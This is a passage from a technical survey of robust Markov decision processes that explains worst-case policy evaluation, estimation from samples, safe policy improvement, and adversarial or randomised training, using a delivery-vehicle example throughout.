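| KL | 0.946 | 4.62 | −0.47 | 4.00 |

Crossing looks worst under the KL set, but the value of the detour does not change because the set allows only outcomes that have nonzero probability in the nominal model. The preference for the detour therefore comes partly from the designers' assumption that nothing can go wrong there.

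Grand-Clément credits the two 2005 papers with efficient backups for KL sets and for L1, L2 and L∞ balls. Wasserstein sets need a little more work, because the evaluator must solve a linear program to find the most damaging way to move probability between states when total transport is limited.

### When the kernel changes during a run

The definition of worst-case value assumes that nature chooses one kernel and keeps it. But another driver, or a vehicle whose software keeps learning, may behave differently at each encounter. One might expect an adversary that picks new rows at every step, based on the full history, to do more damage than any fixed error.

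For a rectangular set and a *stationary* policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, an adversary that can change rows at every step cannot push the value lower than the worst fixed kernel does. In every state s, v(s) is the minimum, over the available rows, of the expected reward plus γ times the worst-case value of the next state. This sum is therefore at least v(s) whichever row the adversary picks and whatever happened before. Applying this bound at every step shows that the agent's expected total discounted reward from s is at least v(s), and the worst fixed kernel gives exactly v(s).

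The same evaluation therefore covers both kinds of error. Crossing is worth 2.16 if the other firm's software always gives way with probability 0.96, and at least 2.16 if that probability varies between 0.96 and 1 in response to what the vehicle does. The guarantee no longer holds if the software learns behaviour outside the set, such as giving way only 90 per cent of the time.

The kind of rectangularity has to match what the adversary can see before it chooses. Grand-Clément shows that an adversary that sees both the state and the action first can do what an (s,a)-rectangular set allows, while one that sees only the state can do what an s-rectangular set allows. At the fork, the right kind depends on whether the opponent must arrange the two destinations before the coin lands or can wait until afterwards.

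The equivalence can fail for a policy with memory, as in the fork example, and for a set that is not rectangular. In the friction example, an adversary that could make the floor slippery for the junction and rough for the crate would lower the value from 6.03 to 4.09, which is the worst-case value under rectangularity.

An adversary can gain from changing the kernel over time even if it must choose before seeing the current state. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, where the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One kernel always sends the agent to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the set also contains all mixtures of the two. The adversary can make the agent move at every step by alternating between the two kernels, so the return is 0. With γ = 0.9, the worst fixed mixture gives the agent a return of about 4.99.

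### A cruder bound

There is a quicker way to limit the damage from a wrong model, without solving for the worst case. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and action and lie between 0 and 1, so that every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Moving probability ρ between next states then changes the expected value of the next state by at most ρ/(1 − γ). After discounting, the error from one step is at most γρ/(1 − γ). It can recur at every later step, which multiplies the total by up to 1/(1 − γ) again:

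| v under P − v under the nominal model | ≤ γρ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.02, the bound is 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is still informative. With γ = 0.99 and the same ρ, the bound is 198, but no value can exceed 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible value.

The bound is loose because it assumes that every error moves probability from a state with the highest possible value to one with the lowest. The robust Bellman equation uses the states' actual values. If the states' worst-case values differ by at most 1, the loss with γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.02 is at most 0.99 × 0.02 × 1/0.01 = 1.98, a hundredth of the crude figure.

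The two methods give nearly the same value for the delivery vehicle. Its outcomes range from −90 to 10 and it makes two crossings, so the crude bound on the loss is 2 × 0.02 × 100 = 4. This gives a lower bound of 2.04 on the value, compared with the exact 2.16. The crude bound is most useful for short tasks that can end in disaster, where one bad transition leads from the best outcome to the worst. It also holds for non-rectangular sets, as long as every row stays within the radius.

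### Why non-rectangular sets are hard

A common cause, such as friction, can link errors in different rows of the transition kernel. Wang and Si (2026) also give a statistical reason for the link in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*. A joint confidence region limits the combined error of the whole kernel, so a large error in one row leaves less room for errors in the others.

When rows are linked, the evaluator can no longer minimise each one separately. Grand-Clément and colleagues cite Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's proof that evaluating a fixed policy is *NP-hard* for general uncertainty sets. A polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems for which researchers have found no such method after decades of study.

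Grand-Clément's notes adapt a short proof by Joel Goh and coauthors. The proof starts from the *Hamiltonian cycle problem*, which is to decide whether a route along the one-way roads of a map can visit each of n towns exactly once and return to the start. Each town becomes a state, and nature chooses the probabilities of taking each road. The agent makes no decisions. It starts in the first town and earns 1 whenever it is there, so nature tries to keep the agent away for as long as possible.

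If nature could choose the rows independently, it might send the agent to another part of the map forever. The proof prevents this by also requiring the probabilities of arriving in each town to add up to 1. This condition links the rows and keeps the average time between visits to the first town to at most n steps. Because of discounting, the agent's value is lowest when every return takes exactly n steps, and it then equals 1/(1 − γⁿ). This is possible only if the map has a route that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start. A fast algorithm for computing the worst-case value would therefore also give a fast algorithm for the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

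The result concerns the hardest cases, and some linked sets are easy to evaluate. For example, if a set has only a handful of possible kernels, the evaluator can try each one.

For general sets, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use projected Langevin dynamics, a search that moves downhill on the return, with random noise added to keep it from getting stuck in local minima. The running time grows exponentially with the numbers of states and actions, but they report that it works well in their experiments.

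### A shared error budget

One linked set that has received special attention limits the total error. Suppose the vehicle's designers believe that the errors at the two junctions add up to at most 0.02, instead of allowing 0.02 at each. Splitting this error evenly gives a value of 100 × 0.97² − 90 = 4.09, while putting it all at one junction gives 100 × 0.98 × 0.96 − 90 = 4.08. The worst-case value is therefore 4.08, compared with 2.16 for the rectangular set, and crossing is once again better than an error-free detour.

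For each way of splitting the budget, the remaining problem is rectangular. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact for uncertainty sets that place one Lp limit on the whole kernel. L1 adds up the absolute errors in all the rows, L2 adds up their squares, and so on.

Trying every split would take too long in a large problem. Kumar and colleagues get round this with a property of the worst kernel: in their setting, nature changes every row in the same direction, and only the size of the change differs between rows. If b gives the size of the change in each state, averaged over the policy's actions, and k gives the common direction, then the worst-case return is

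J_worst = J − γ max over b and k of (d · b)(k · v) / (1 + γ k · v_b)

J is the nominal return, v is the nominal value function, and d is the expected discounted number of visits to each state under the policy. The last term, v_b, is the value function the policy would have if the errors b were its rewards. Nature gains by concentrating errors in states the agent visits often and by steering the agent away from valuable states. Every quantity except b and k comes from the nominal model, so the evaluator does not need to solve a robust Bellman equation.

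The algorithm finds the maximum loss by bisection, checking at each step whether any split of the budget can cause a loss as large as the midpoint of the remaining range. Kumar and colleagues work out this check only for L2. In tests with eight actions and equal computing time, their method found much larger losses than random sampling of kernels. A general-purpose optimiser found slightly larger losses than their method on average, but it sometimes got stuck on a poor answer.

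The method assumes that the radius is small enough for every changed row to remain a valid probability distribution. Any zero in a nominal row breaks this assumption, because the set then includes rows with a negative probability, and most large models have many zeros. The vehicle's kernel also has zeros, so the calculation above was done by hand. The check for L2 is approximate and can miss the worst split, so the reported worst-case value may be too high. Kumar and colleagues show that the known NP-hardness proof does not carry over to their sets, but this does not show that every Lp set is easy. Wang and Si credit this line of work with a polynomial-time method for the L1 case.

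A shared budget also needs justification. Kumar and colleagues argue that rectangular sets are too cautious because they include kernels in which every row has a large error at once, which is very unlikely. This argument is reasonable when the errors come from independent samples, but much less convincing if they have a common cause, such as new software in the other firm's vehicle that makes it give way less often at both junctions.

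When no exact method fits, an evaluator can bound the worst-case value from above and below. Enlarging the uncertainty set until it is rectangular gives a lower bound, and the policy's value under any kernel in the original set gives an upper bound. For the shared budget of 0.02, the lower bound is 2.16, and putting the whole error at one junction gives an upper bound of 4.08. If the lower bound is acceptable, the evaluator does not need to narrow the gap.

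## Estimating the worst-case value from data

The calculations so far assumed that the evaluator knows the nominal kernel. Usually the evaluator has only samples from it, such as recorded transitions or simulator runs, and no data from the worst-case environment. But the nominal kernel and the radius together determine the uncertainty set, so an evaluator that can estimate the nominal rows can also estimate the worst-case value. Errors in the estimated rows carry over into that value and don't always average out.

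Most theoretical results assume a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the evaluator asks about.

### Why one observed next state is not enough

In ordinary evaluation, a single observed next state s′ gives an *unbiased* estimate of the expected value of the next state. The estimate w(s′) may be far off in any one case, but its average over many draws is correct. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows that no such estimate exists for a total variation set. Take two next states, A worth 0 and B worth 1, and a radius of 1/2:

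- If the nominal row always leads to A, the robust backup is 0.
- If it always leads to B, nature moves half the probability to A and the backup is 1/2.
- If A and B are equally likely, nature moves all of B's probability to A and the backup is 0.

An estimate based on one next state must return 0 after A and 1/2 after B to be correct when the next state is certain. When A and B are equally likely, this estimate averages 1/4, but the true backup is 0.

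The average of any estimate made from one sampled next state is linear in the row's probabilities. Such an estimate can therefore be unbiased for the contamination backup, which is also linear, but not for the total variation backup, which is nonlinear. For contamination, *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025) uses the estimate (1 − θ) w(s′) + θ min w. At the vehicle's second junction with θ = 0.02, this estimate is 8 after a successful crossing and −90 after a collision. Its average is 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × (−90) = 6.04, which is the exact backup.

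### Plug-in estimates

The simplest remedy is to draw n next states for the same state and action, treat their observed frequencies as the row, and compute the robust backup of that row. Let the *span* be the difference between the highest and lowest worth of any next state. Wang proves that the average absolute error of this plug-in estimate is at most

span / (2√n)

The number of states does not appear in this bound, although estimating the whole row to a given total variation distance takes more data when there are more possible next states. The proof rewrites the backup in terms of the probability that the next state's value exceeds each threshold. Nature lowers each of these probabilities by ρ, or to zero if the probability is below ρ. Each original probability is a simple proportion, so n samples estimate it with a standard error of at most 1/(2√n).

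On average, the plug-in estimate is never too low and is often too high. In the example with A and B equally likely, a sample with too many Bs raises the estimate above 0, but a sample with too few cannot lower it below 0. With 100 samples, the average estimate is about 0.02. This bias is dangerous because it makes a policy's worst case look better than it is. Wang shows that the bias is at most span/(4√n), but a bias of b in every backup can accumulate to γb/(1 − γ) in the discounted value.

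The bias is often much smaller than its bound. In the earlier example of the crossing with a 0.01 chance of an early delivery worth 20, the bound is 2.75 when ρ = 0.02 and there are 100 samples, but the actual bias is about 0.01. Almost all of this bias arises because early deliveries sometimes make up more than 2 per cent of the sample.

### Solving the dual problem

For a total variation set, the dual form of the backup is

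backup = min w + max over α of { Σ p(s′) min( w(s′) − min w, α ) − ρα }

where α lies between 0 and the span. The formula clips every next state's advantage over the worst state at the level α, then subtracts a charge of ρα. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use a dual of this kind because, like the KL dual, it leaves only one number to search for. With sampled data, the evaluator only has to try 0 and the observed advantages.

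For a fixed α, the expression in braces is an average that samples estimate without bias. The plug-in estimate is biased because it uses the same samples to choose the best α and to compute the average. The evaluator can instead choose α using half the samples and compute the average using the other half. Since no α can give more than the true maximum, this estimate is at or below the true backup on average, so any bias is conservative.

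### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Large batches reduce the bias but are expensive if the evaluator needs a new one for every update. *Multilevel Monte Carlo* uses small batches most of the time and occasionally a large one to correct them. Xu and colleagues use a version with a maximum level M:

1. Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. Let N be the number of tails, or M if there are more than M tails.
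2. Draw 2^(N+1) next states.
3. Compute the plug-in backup from the full batch, from the odd-numbered half and from the even-numbered half.
4. Let Δ be the full-batch backup minus the average of the two half-batch backups.
5. Divide Δ by the probability of getting this N, and add the result to the plug-in backup of the first next state alone.

Δ measures how much the estimate changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability of N makes up for the rarity of large batches, so on average the corrections add up to the plug-in estimate from the largest possible batch. With M = 10, the method has the bias of a plug-in estimate with 2,048 samples but uses only 12 samples on average.

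The drawback is more noise, because the method sometimes multiplies Δ by 1,024. Earlier versions had no cap and needed an infinite number of samples on average, because the batch size grew faster than its probability fell. Xu and colleagues prove that with the cap the variance grows only linearly with M. Their bound on the bias contains the factor 1 + 1/ρ, which makes it uninformative for ρ = 0.02 and M = 10. Wang's plug-in bound is more useful here because it limits the bias to about 0.6 per cent of the span.

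### Robust temporal-difference learning

*Temporal-difference learning* estimates a policy's value without first building a model. It keeps a table of estimated values, and after moving from s to s′ with reward r it adjusts the entry for s by a small step η:

v(s) ← v(s) + η [ r + γ v(s′) − v(s) ]

The robust version of temporal-difference learning replaces the target r + γ v(s′) with an estimate of the robust backup. For a contamination set, this estimate needs only the observed transition. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, the method can use the multilevel estimate. Taking many small steps averages out noise but not bias, so the method works well with a noisy estimate that has little bias.

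Xu and colleagues apply it to the long-run average reward per step, with no discounting. In each round, their algorithm samples every state-action pair, updates the whole table, and subtracts the value of a reference state from every entry. The subtraction is harmless because the values in this setting are only defined up to a constant. A second loop then keeps the values fixed and estimates the average reward. The number of samples needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², the same rate as in ordinary evaluation, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

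The result assumes that, under every kernel in the set, the policy can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. The delivery vehicle does not satisfy this because a collision ends the run, though a warehouse that repairs vehicles and sends them out again might. Roch, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, note that the requirement to reach every state holds if the nominal kernel satisfies it and the radius is small enough, and that the 1/ε² rate leaves out a contraction factor that is usually unknown. Their method finds a near-optimal policy for KL and chi-squared sets at almost the same rate without relying on a contraction. It pulls each update back towards the starting guess and uses a weighted multilevel estimate with less bias.

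A table of values can't cover a continuous state, such as a drone's position and velocity, so evaluators often approximate the value function by a weighted sum of chosen features. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* that this can make robust temporal-difference learning diverge. The robust Bellman update shrinks the largest error, but fitting the weights minimises the average squared error, and the two steps together may not shrink either. One earlier guarantee required every worst-case transition probability to be less than 1/γ times its nominal value, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, that limits every increase to about 1 per cent.

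Li and colleagues avoid this restriction by changing the uncertainty set. In each state, nature chooses a mixture of K known simulators, for example one each for low, normal and peak demand. The evaluator can sample from all of them, so it no longer has to infer the worst case from nominal data alone. The method again needs about 1/ε² samples to reduce the error to ε, not counting any error that the features introduce. Like sets based on physical parameters, this set offers no protection against errors outside it, which here are those that no mixture of the simulators can reproduce.

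### How much data different sets require

The best-known comparisons between sets concern finding a near-optimal policy, not evaluating a given one, but both tasks rely on the same backups. With a generative model, S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the ordinary problem needs about SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a total variation set of radius ρ, Chi and colleagues give the rate

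SA / ( (1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε² )

which is never larger than the ordinary rate. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1 it is ten times smaller.

This is possible because nature can move probability ρ to the same worst state from every state, which makes the states' values more alike. The span of the worst-case values is at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)), or about 9 in this example, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100. A smaller span reduces the effect of sampling errors on the estimate.

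*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) established this result and showed that the opposite can hold for chi-squared sets. One reason is the support restriction, which makes the estimate depend on whether a rare event appears in the data. For an accident with a nominal probability of 1 in 10,000 and a chi-squared radius of 0.01, the worst-case probability is about 11 in 10,000 if the model includes the accident and 0 if it doesn't. Under a total variation set with the same radius, the probabilities are 101 in 10,000 and 100 in 10,000.

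KL sets have a similar weakness. The bounds in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) depend on the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. The table shows the samples needed, as a multiple of the ordinary requirement, for γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.1 and a smallest positive probability of 0.001. It uses the published rates, again without constants and logarithms.

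| Kind of set | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | 11 | 33 |
| KL | 11 | 350 |

Since equal radii do not mean equal errors, the multiples are only a rough guide. For KL radii below both (1 − γ)² and the smallest positive probability, Wang and colleagues obtain the ordinary rate. When the radius is large enough, nature can make any possible outcome certain. For the vehicle, this takes a radius of ln 50, or about 3.9, because a collision has nominal probability 0.02. The evaluator then only needs to know which outcomes are possible, and the number of samples required no longer depends on ε. In practice, the smallest positive probability is unknown, because the evaluator cannot tell from data how rare an unseen event is.

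### Using records from another policy

Hospitals and warehouses often cannot try out a new policy just to evaluate it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the new policy's value from records of a different policy. The robust version also allows for a change in the environment, or for records that misrepresent it. For example, if dispatchers sent vehicles across a junction only when it looked quiet, but did not record how it looked, the records would overstate how safe it is to cross at other times.

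Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, let nature multiply each transition probability by a factor between 1/Λ and Λ. Λ = 1 allows no change, and Λ = 2 lets any probability halve or double. The robust backup is then

(1/Λ) × (mean worth of the next state) + (1 − 1/Λ) × (mean worth in the worst τ of cases)

where τ = 1/(Λ + 1). At the vehicle's second junction with Λ = 2, the overall mean is 8 and the mean of the worst third is 4, so the backup is 6. This agrees with the direct calculation, in which the probability of a collision doubles to 0.04.

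Their estimator first learns three functions from the records:

- q(s, a) is the worst-case value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy.
- β(s, a) is the threshold that separates the worst τ of next-state values from the rest.
- ω(s, a) says how often the policy would meet this state and action under the worst kernel, relative to how often they appear in the records.

An estimate based on q alone inherits all of q's errors. The estimator therefore computes how far q is from satisfying the robust Bellman equation at each recorded transition, multiplies these differences by ω, and adds their average to q's value at the start. The weights are necessary even if the evaluated policy generated the data, because the worst-case kernel may lead that policy to different states.

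The remaining error depends on products of the errors in the learned functions, such as the error in q times the error in ω. If each of these errors shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the estimate's error can shrink at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). The evaluator can then subtract 1.64 standard errors from the estimate to get an approximate 95 per cent lower confidence bound that accounts for both sampling error and a changed environment.

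Bennett and colleagues call a bound *sharp* if even unlimited records could not justify a tighter one. A bound can be valid without being sharp, for example if its derivation allows transition probabilities that the chosen Λ rules out.

They tested the estimator on a simulated control problem with two actions, using 20,000 recorded transitions in each of ten repetitions. The table gives the mean squared error against the true worst-case value.

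| Λ | q alone | ω alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000240 | 0.002722 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.004053 | 0.003584 | 0.003244 |
| 4 | 0.009799 | 0.013862 | 0.008721 |
| 8 | 0.006247 | 0.052643 | 0.005713 |

The combined estimator had the lowest error in every case, but its advantage was large only without uncertainty (Λ = 1). For Λ of 2 or more, its error was 9 to 20 per cent below that of q alone, a difference smaller than the standard deviation reported for q alone. Even in a small simulated problem, the worst-case value was much harder to estimate than the ordinary one. The combined estimator's typical error, the square root of the figure in the table, rose about 25-fold between Λ = 1 and Λ = 2.

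### States that the nominal environment never visits

An agent that learns online, by acting in the nominal environment, sees only the states it reaches there, but a total variation set lets nature send it to others. Suppose a closed loading bay has two exits, one leading to an ordinary delivery worth 10 and the other to an accident worth −1,000. The vehicle never enters the bay under the nominal kernel, but with ρ = 0.01 nature can send it there. If the policy would take the safe exit, nature does more damage by causing a collision instead, and the worst-case value at the second junction is 7. If the policy would take the dangerous exit, nature sends the vehicle to the bay, and the value is −2.1. The vehicle can't learn which exit is safe by making ordinary deliveries, however many it makes.

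*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) uses the term "curse of support shift" for cases where the worst-case dynamics reach states that the training dynamics rarely or never visit. It proves that without further assumptions, an online learner's total regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Regret in each episode is the gap between the best achievable worst-case value and the worst-case value of the learner's policy, so the average gap need not shrink. A generative model avoids the problem because the evaluator can sample transitions from any state, including those the learner would not reach during training.

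For a fixed policy, an evaluator can assign every unvisited state its lowest possible value. This gives a valid lower bound of −2.1 in the example, but the bound is 9.1 too low if the policy would take the safe exit.

Online learning with total variation sets becomes possible again if the lowest worst-case value of any state is known to be zero. The dual formula then has no unknown minimum, and its other terms involve only next states that the nominal environment produces. The vehicle meets this condition if nothing can be worse than a collision, since adding 90 to every final outcome makes a collision worth zero. With the loading bay, the condition fails. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* also extends the method to sets that limit the ratio between new and nominal probabilities, as Λ does. Nature cannot send the vehicle to the bay under such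 a set, so designers who choose one need another reason to believe that the vehicle will never end up there.

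## Using worst-case values to choose and train policies

Designers can use worst-case values to rank existing policies, to decide whether a new policy should replace the one in use, or to serve as the training objective. Ranking requires only the evaluations described so far, but training requires repeating them as the policy changes.

### Ranking policies

*First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Li, Lan and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which ranking by nominal value goes badly wrong. An agent chooses once between two routes. The short route gives a reward of 1 immediately. The long route gives a reward only at its last step, worth 1.01 after discounting, so it is better in the nominal model. Suppose that 99 of the steps on the long route each succeed with probability 0.99 instead of 1, and that a failed run gets no reward. The long route is then worth 1.01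 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37. If the uncertainty set contains both models, ranking by worst-case value puts the short route first and gives up only about 1 per cent of the nominal value.

When policies are neural networks that control robots, evaluators can usually rank them only approximately. In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) multiply a simulated robot's mass and friction by factors between 0.2 and 1.8, which gives a grid of 121 environments. They score a policy by its lowest average reward among the environments at a chosen distance from the nominal one. This takes little computation, but it covers only two parameters and can miss failures between grid points.

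Even an exact ranking by worst-case value does not settle whether to switch policies, because two policies may have different worst kernels. At a total variation radius of 0.02, an error-free detour worth 4 ranks above crossing, which has a worst-case value of 2.16. But if the nominal model is right, a firm that switches from crossing to the detour loses 2.04 on every run.

### Deciding whether to replace the current policy

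*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) calls a new policy safe if its true value is at least that of the *baseline*, the policy in use. The standard test accepts a new policy only if its worst-case value is at least the baseline's *best-case* value. Any policy that passes is safe if the uncertainty set contains the true transition kernel.

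This test is so strict that it can reject a policy that is better than the baseline under every kernel in the set. Suppose the baseline crosses both junctions and earns 10 per delivery, and a new policy crosses the same way but unloads faster and earns 11. With a radius of 0.02, each crossing succeeds with a probability between 0.96 and 1, so the new policy is worth between 3.08 and 11 and the baseline between 2.16 and 10. The new policy fails the test because its worst-case value, 3.08, is less than the baseline's best-case value, 10. When the errors are large, even a policy identical to the baseline can fail.

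Petrik and colleagues therefore compare the two policies under the same kernel. The *worst-case gain* of a policy π over the baseline π_B is

min over P in 𝒫 of [ value of π under P − value of π_B under P ]

In the example, the gain equals the probability of a successful run. It is therefore at least 0.96², or about 0.92, so the firm can safely switch. In the paper's own example, the optimal policy has a worst-case value of −9 and the baseline has a best-case value of +10, but the optimal policy's gain over the baseline is 1 whichever kernel is true.

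The policy with the highest worst-case gain may have to randomise. Suppose one change to the baseline gains 1 under kernel A and nothing under kernel B, while another change does the reverse. Neither guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an expected gain of 1/2.

Finding the worst-case gain over the baseline is NP-hard even when the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. Where both policies take the same action, one transition row affects both of their values. To minimize the gain, nature must trade off lowering the new policy's value against raising the baseline's. The best trade-off depends on its choices in other rows, so it can no longer treat each row separately.

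Petrik and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the model has no errors in the rows the baseline uses. The baseline's value is then a known constant, and the problem becomes ordinary worst-case planning. The assumption is reasonable when most of the data come from running the baseline, but the safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of those rows. The resulting policy departs from the baseline only where the model is good. In a simulated customer-service problem with few samples, this method improved on the baseline much more than the strict test did, while optimising the nominal model could produce a policy much worse than the baseline. The method also did best in most cases in a simulation of electricity trading with a battery.

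### The max-min Bellman equation

Robust training looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value. For an s-rectangular set, this highest value satisfies

v(s) = max over π(· | s) min over q in 𝒫(s) of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ qₐ(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the equation becomes simpler:

v(s) = maxₐ min over q in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ q(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Taking a maximum over actions preserves the contraction property, so value iteration still converges. Suppose the vehicle can leave its route at the second junction by an error-free side road worth 7. In the nominal model, crossing that junction is worth 8, so the vehicle should cross. With a total variation radius of 0.02, crossing has a worst-case value of 6, so the vehicle should take the side road. The worst-case value of crossing the first junction is then 0.96 × 7 − 0.04 × 90 = 3.12, which is still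 less than the detour's 4.

In these equations, the designer chooses first and nature responds. If nature chose first, the designer could pick the best policy for that kernel, so the value would be the same or higher. Grand-Clément proves that both orders give the same value when an s-rectangular set is closed and convex (a convex set contains every mixture of its members). An (s,a)-rectangular set does not need to be convex for the two values to be equal.

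The fork described earlier, with its two possible kernels, shows why convexity matters. If nature commits first, the agent always picks the right action and gets 4.74. If the agent commits first to a rule without memory, it can guarantee at most 2.37. If all mixtures of the two kernels are also allowed, nature can commit to one in which each action leads to the good state half the time, and the value is 2.37 in either order. Memory no longer helps the agent, because neither action is better than the other.

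When the two orders agree, the best robust policy is also optimal for one particular kernel. But knowing that kernel is not enough to find the policy, because other policies can be optimal for it too. For example, every policy earns 2.37 in the half-and-half kernel, but only the policy of tossing a coin guarantees 2.37 under all the other kernels.

The best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise. At the fork, a policy that always picks the same action has a worst-case value of 0. Nature must choose one arrangement for both actions, so tossing a coin avoids a value of 0 under either arrangement. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, each action has its own worst case regardless of how often the agent uses it, so the agent can take the action with the highest worst-case value. Grand-Clément notes that randomised policies can be hard to justify to the people who must carry them out,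 for example when the actions are medical treatments.

### Where gradient methods get stuck

Designers usually train neural networks by making many small changes, each in the direction that improves the score fastest. A robust version, projected subgradient descent, repeatedly finds the worst kernel for the current policy and takes a small step that improves the policy under that kernel. Several papers claimed that this method always gets close to the best robust policy if its steps are small enough and it can find the worst kernel exactly.

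Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, disprove the claim with an example that has three states, two actions and two kernels. Always choosing one action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always choosing the other has a worst-case cost of 0.505. Training that starts from the second policy stays there, because the policy has the same cost under both kernels and any small change that lowers the cost under one raises it under the other. With either kernel alone, gradient steps would find the optimum.

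They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard when the set is a finite list of kernels. This matters in practice because many designers have such a list, in the form of a few simulators with different settings. Designers can easily evaluate a policy on a short list, but finding the best policy for that list can be intractable.

The guarantee does hold if every policy has a unique worst kernel, or if each action has a well-defined worst-case value, as it does in (s,a)-rectangular sets. In the paper with the two-route example, Li and colleagues prove that a related gradient method for (s,a)-rectangular sets gets within ε of the optimum in a number of iterations proportional to log(1/ε). Value iteration works for all s-rectangular sets, but it is still unknown whether projected subgradient descent does.

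### Early methods for neural networks

Many training methods use a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value of the policy's actions. After each move, the method adjusts the critic towards a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, made this target pessimistic. They computed the next state in three simulators, for example with three different pole lengths in a pole-balancing task, and used the lowest of the three values. The agent acted only in the nominal simulator.

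In tests on nine simulated control tasks, with environment settings that neither kind of agent had seen in training, the robust agents did better than ordinary ones. Giving the ordinary agents more data, and more varied data, did not close the gap. The method takes a new minimum at every step, so the pole's length can in effect change while the pole is falling. This makes the set rectangular and avoids the hardness result for fixed lists, but it also means the method guards against changes that no real pole undergoes.

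Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network to act as nature. They reasoned that errors in a physical model act like extra forces. Higher friction, for instance, acts like a force opposing motion at each point of contact. The adversary applies forces to chosen parts of a simulated robot, such as its feet, and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between improving the robot's policy and improving the adversary's, while the other is held fixed. The limit on the adversary's force serves as the radius. If it is too high, the robot can never succeed and learns nothing useful.

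They trained 50 policies per task with different random starting points. Without any disturbance, the best adversarially trained policy scored higher than the best ordinary one on two walking tasks (5,854 against 5,418, and 5,444 against 5,093) and about the same on the other three tasks. The adversarially trained policies also held up better when the robot's mass or friction changed. In another test, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it. This roughly evaluates the worst case, but it can overstate the worst-case value because training may not find the most damaging adversary.

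Training against a single adversary can also produce a policy that fails when the adversary's behavior changes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot walking east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on north, the robot learns to lean north all the time and may fall over when the wind stops. An adversary that varies its force randomly at each step does not help, because the gusts cancel out and the robot never experiences a steady wind from an unknown side.

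One way to make a policy more robust is to train several adversaries from different random starting points and pick one at random for each run. If a robot learns to cope with a northerly wind, an adversary can do more damage by switching to a southerly one. In tests on three simulated robots, training against a single adversary did not consistently make the policy more robust, and newly trained adversaries could exploit it. Training against a population of adversaries improved robustness in every case.

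### Averaging over models instead

*Domain randomisation* is a simpler alternative. The designer draws physical parameters, such as mass and friction, at random for each training run and trains the policy to do well on average.

Suppose the success probability at both junctions is equally likely to be 0.94, 0.98 or 1. Crossing is then worth −1.64, 6.04 or 10. The average is 4.80, so domain randomisation favours crossing over an error-free detour worth 4. The minimum is −1.64, so a designer who plans for the worst case chooses the detour. The EPOpt method is a compromise that trains only on the sampled models where the policy does worst.

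Domain randomisation needs a plausible distribution over models, while worst-case training needs only a set of models. However, domain randomisation preserves correlations between errors because it holds the parameters fixed throughout a run. Vinitsky and colleagues point out its weakness, which is that a policy can raise its average performance by doing well in easy models and badly in hard ones.

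Experiments do not consistently favour either robust training or domain randomisation. Mankowitz and colleagues report that their robust agents outperformed domain randomisation, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues found that adversary populations and domain randomisation performed about equally well. The second comparison was a demanding test for adversary populations because the randomised agents trained on the same parameter ranges that the researchers used to tune the other methods.

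### Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, do without an adversary that produces forces. They use the dual formula for KL sets, in which the only unknown is the price λ. Their method, RAPO, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator and record what happens.
2. For each recorded state and action, sample several next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters, and let the critic estimate their values.
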